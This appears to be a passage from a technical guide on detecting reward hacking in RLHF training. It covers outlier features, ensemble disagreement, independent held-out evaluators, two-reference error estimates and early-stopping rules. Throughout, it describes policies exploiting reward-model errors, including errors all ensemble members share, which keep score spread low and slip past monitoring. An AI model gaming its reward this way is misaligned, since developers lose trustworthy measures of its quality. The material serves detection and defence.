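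A reward model's internal features can provide another warning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model whose features, z, keep mainly the information that predicts preferences. They measured how far each response is from the starting policy's responses by the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's features. Suppose there are two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response 1 unit from the mean on both has a D² of 1 + 25 = 26. If the features are normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary responses exceed 9.2, so this one is an outlier.

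The share of outliers should be about 1% at the start of training. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. The method doesn't rely on disagreement between ensemble members, so it can detect a flaw that they all reward. But it checks each response separately, so it may miss a policy that writes far too many lists if each list looks ordinary. Counting the lists would show the change.

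The next table gives the most likely reading of common patterns.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Combined and held-out scores rise, spread is steady | Real improvement | Continue |
| Combined score rises, held-out score falls, spread rises | The policy exploits some members' errors | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and use a more cautious rule |
| Combined score rises, held-out score falls, spread stays low | The policy exploits an error that all members share | Stop and collect new labels, since another rule is unlikely to help |
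| One member's score rises much faster than the rest | A faulty member, or one with a wider scale | Check its scale, then test it on labelled responses |
| Spread and held-out score both rise | New kinds of response, possibly good ones | Have people label the most disputed responses |
| KL divergence rises, held-out score is flat | Movement without improvement | Strengthen the KL penalty or stop |
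| Length or format leaves its normal range | The members reward the format itself | Have people compare responses of similar length and format |
| Held-out score rises, but people prefer older responses | The evaluator shares the members' error | Replace the evaluator |
| No score improves from the start | Too much pessimism or too strong a KL penalty | Weaken one of them |

A high KL divergence alone is a poor reason to stop training. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward model PET, described earlier, moved 114 nats from its starting point and still wrote good summaries.

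### How disagreement changed in real runs

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO training. With clean labels, it started low and almost tripled under the mean, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With 25% of the labels flipped, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5 times under the mean and 20% under the variance penalty. Adding a small KL penalty slightly lowered the final variance.

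An alarm should not depend only on the ratio to the baseline, because under the mean that ratio was larger with clean labels, but the absolute increase was larger with noisy ones.

Rank agreement does not depend on the members' scales. As noted earlier, it fell while Eisenstein and colleagues trained their policies, but a fall can have a harmless cause. As a policy becomes more consistent, its responses to a prompt may become so similar that small scoring errors determine their order. The developer can check for this by having the members rank a mixture of old and new responses, which should differ more in quality.

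### Why a low spread can mislead

A variance penalty trains the policy to reduce the same spread in scores that the developer is monitoring. The penalty lowers the reward when one member badly overrates a response, but not when all of them overrate it equally. Training therefore steers the policy away from individual errors and towards shared ones, which do not increase the spread.

The 20% rise under the variance penalty could therefore mean that the policy avoided errors or that it found errors the members agreed on. In that experiment, the gold reward supported the first explanation. Without a gold model, a developer needs a held-out evaluator to tell which happened. The outlier measure has the same problem if it becomes part of the reward, as in a second method from Miao and colleagues that penalises distant responses.

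Leaving one or two members out of the reward should make the spread of scores more informative, because the policy isn't trained to raise their scores. Ideally, these members would have different pretraining from the others.

*Pessimism's Paradox* seems to offer direct evidence on whether spread tracks the gap between proxy and true reward. The researchers compared three policies that differed in how cautious their first stage of training was, using accuracy on school maths problems as the true reward. From the least to the most cautious starting point, the average spread was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and the reported damage from reward hacking was 31, 43 and 146. Spread and damage ranked the policies in the same order, but spread gave little indication of how large the damage was. Between the last two policies, spread rose by 3% while damage more than tripled. With only three policies, the two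 rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The paper describes the correlation between spread and gap within each run as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", without numbers. The gap is also hard to interpret. It is the proxy reward divided by its starting size, minus the accuracy divided by its starting value, and it was negative for most of training. By this definition, a negative gap means that accuracy had the higher relative value, but the paper interprets it as the proxy overestimating true performance.

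In the least cautious run, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula adds roughly 0.0000001 to the starting accuracy before dividing by it, so a starting accuracy of zero and a later accuracy of 36% would produce this number. If that is what happened, almost any correct answer in that run would have hidden the damage, because only positive gaps count as damage. This would also undermine the paper's main claim that a more cautious first stage leads to more reward hacking. The study is therefore very weak evidence about how well spread tracks the gap.

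### Choosing the held-out evaluator

An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members can make the same errors. For example, each time Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, T5-XXL gave higher scores to the summaries produced with the largest pretrain ensemble, while judgements from the independent PaLM 2 model showed over-optimisation. A developer who relied on T5-XXL would have kept training for too long.

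Splitting the preference data is not enough either. In a 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap probably understated the over-optimisation.

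The evaluator should therefore come from a different model family, be trained on different judgements and play no part in the reward. Exact checks, such as matching a known answer or running tests on code, are better still when the task allows them. Human raters should also compare some responses from each stage of training, because the evaluator can become unreliable as the policy changes.

The held-out score will normally rise more slowly than the combined score, and this alone is not a sign of over-optimisation. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with the largest members, the gap between the selecting model's score and that of separately pretrained models grew from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64, but the other models' scores consistently rose about 76% as much as the selecting model's. The winner's curse would produce this widening gap with a steady ratio. The developer should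 worry when the held-out score rises by a smaller fraction of each new gain in the combined score, and should stop when the held-out score falls as the combined score rises.

### Measuring shared error with two references

A held-out evaluator can also help estimate how much error the members share, but its own errors distort the estimate. Subtracting the evaluator's score from each member's score puts the same evaluator error into every difference, where it looks like error the members share. Suppose five members and the evaluator all have independent errors with a variance of 1. The members' apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the effective number of members seems to be 1.67 instead of 5. The spread between the members does not change, because the evaluator's error cancels out.

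Afrin and Shihab remove this distortion by using two references with independent errors. They calculate the ensemble's apparent error against each reference, then take the covariance of the two apparent errors. In the following example, the errors of the ensemble and of both references average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

| Response | True quality | Ensemble mean | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Apparent error, reference 1 | Apparent error, reference 2 | Product |
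|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The ensemble is always wrong by 1 point, so the variance of its error is 1. Using either reference alone gives an apparent variance of 2. The average product is 1, the correct value.

Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation with four members, where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. As the noise in the references increased, the variance estimated from a single reference rose from 0.871 to 1.626, while the estimate from two references stayed at about 0.62.

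The method fails if the references' errors are not independent. The main danger is a bias that both references share with the ensemble, such as a preference for long answers, because it cancels out of both apparent errors and makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is. Two references from different sources, such as an exact check and a learned judge, are therefore safer than two similar language models.

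Real reference models can fail this requirement badly. The rank correlation between two reward models, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, was 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both scores were true quality plus independent noise, the correlation should not be negative. On open-ended prompts, the estimated loss from choosing the response the ensemble scored highest instead of the best response was 4.0 when measured with one model and 7.3 with the other.

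Afrin and Shihab also turn the method into a certificate, which is an upper limit on the selected response's error that holds with a stated probability. It requires

- score ranges fixed in advance
- an aggregation rule chosen without the certification data
- independent prompts with two independently sampled responses each
- reference errors that average zero for each prompt and are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error
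- later candidates from the same distribution as the certified responses.

Comparing the two responses to each prompt removes the prompt offsets. If v is the upper estimate of the error variance, c the largest possible error, K the number of candidates and δ the allowed chance of failure, the limit is

√(2v log(K/δ)) + (c/3) log(K/δ)

Afrin and Shihab tried this on maths problems with 80 pairs of responses, and the certificate was uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, aggregation rule and number of candidates. The median estimated variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

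Even that would not make this certificate useful. With their settings of c = 2, K = 32 and δ = 0.025, the second term alone is 4.8, although no error can exceed 2. Their tighter formula still gives 2.9 if the variance is exactly 0.017. For now, the two-reference calculation is better as a rough estimate than as a guarantee. It also can't certify a policy that is still training, because the distribution of responses keeps changing.

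### When to stop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint, but only in a simulation of training jobs on a shared computing cluster. The simulation evaluated each run after every 15% of its length. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped, while in the rest it kept rising.

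With the default noise, the rule stopped 99% of the over-optimising runs. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss detected only 38% of them, and its alarms were correct no more often than if it had stopped every reinforcement-learning run.

The published false-alarm rate of 1.5% is too low, because it seems to count other kinds of training job that were unlikely to trigger the rule. The published figures imply a rate of about 2.3% among healthy reinforcement-learning runs. The next table makes the same correction at other noise levels, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each evaluation. For comparison, quality dropped by between 0.10 and 0.30 after its peak.

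| Noise, σ | Over-optimising runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 98% | About 5% |
| 0.05 | 89% | About 11% |
| 0.08 | 77% | About 18% |
| 0.12 | 70% | About 22% |

Evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute. The default interval saved 10%, and evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. Waiting for four consecutive falls almost never stopped a run, because too few evaluations remained after the peak.

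Real runs may cause more false alarms, because quality often levels off instead of rising steadily. If true quality is flat and the noise is independent, the chance of seeing two falls in a row at least once in ten evaluations is 77%. A more robust rule would stop the run only when the held-out score is below its previous best by more than two standard errors of the difference, at two evaluations in a row. For a win rate near 50%, and treating the evaluations as independent, this margin is about 6 percentage points with 500 prompts and 3 with 2,000. If an output statistic leaves its normal range, the developer should pause the run and have people read the responses, even if the held-out score is still rising.

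With evaluations after every 10% of the run, this rule typically continues training for about another 20% of the planned run after the peak. It also misses slow declines smaller than the margin and any error that the evaluator shares with the members. The best checkpoint's score is likely to be too high because of the winner's curse. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest score overstates quality by about 1.5 standard errors, or 3 to 4 percentage points with 500 prompts. The developer should therefore score the best few checkpoints again on new prompts before choosing one.

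To improve the policy further after stopping, the developer can collect labels on its latest responses and retrain the reward models. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust method, although it left less room for optimisation than building on the previous round's policy.
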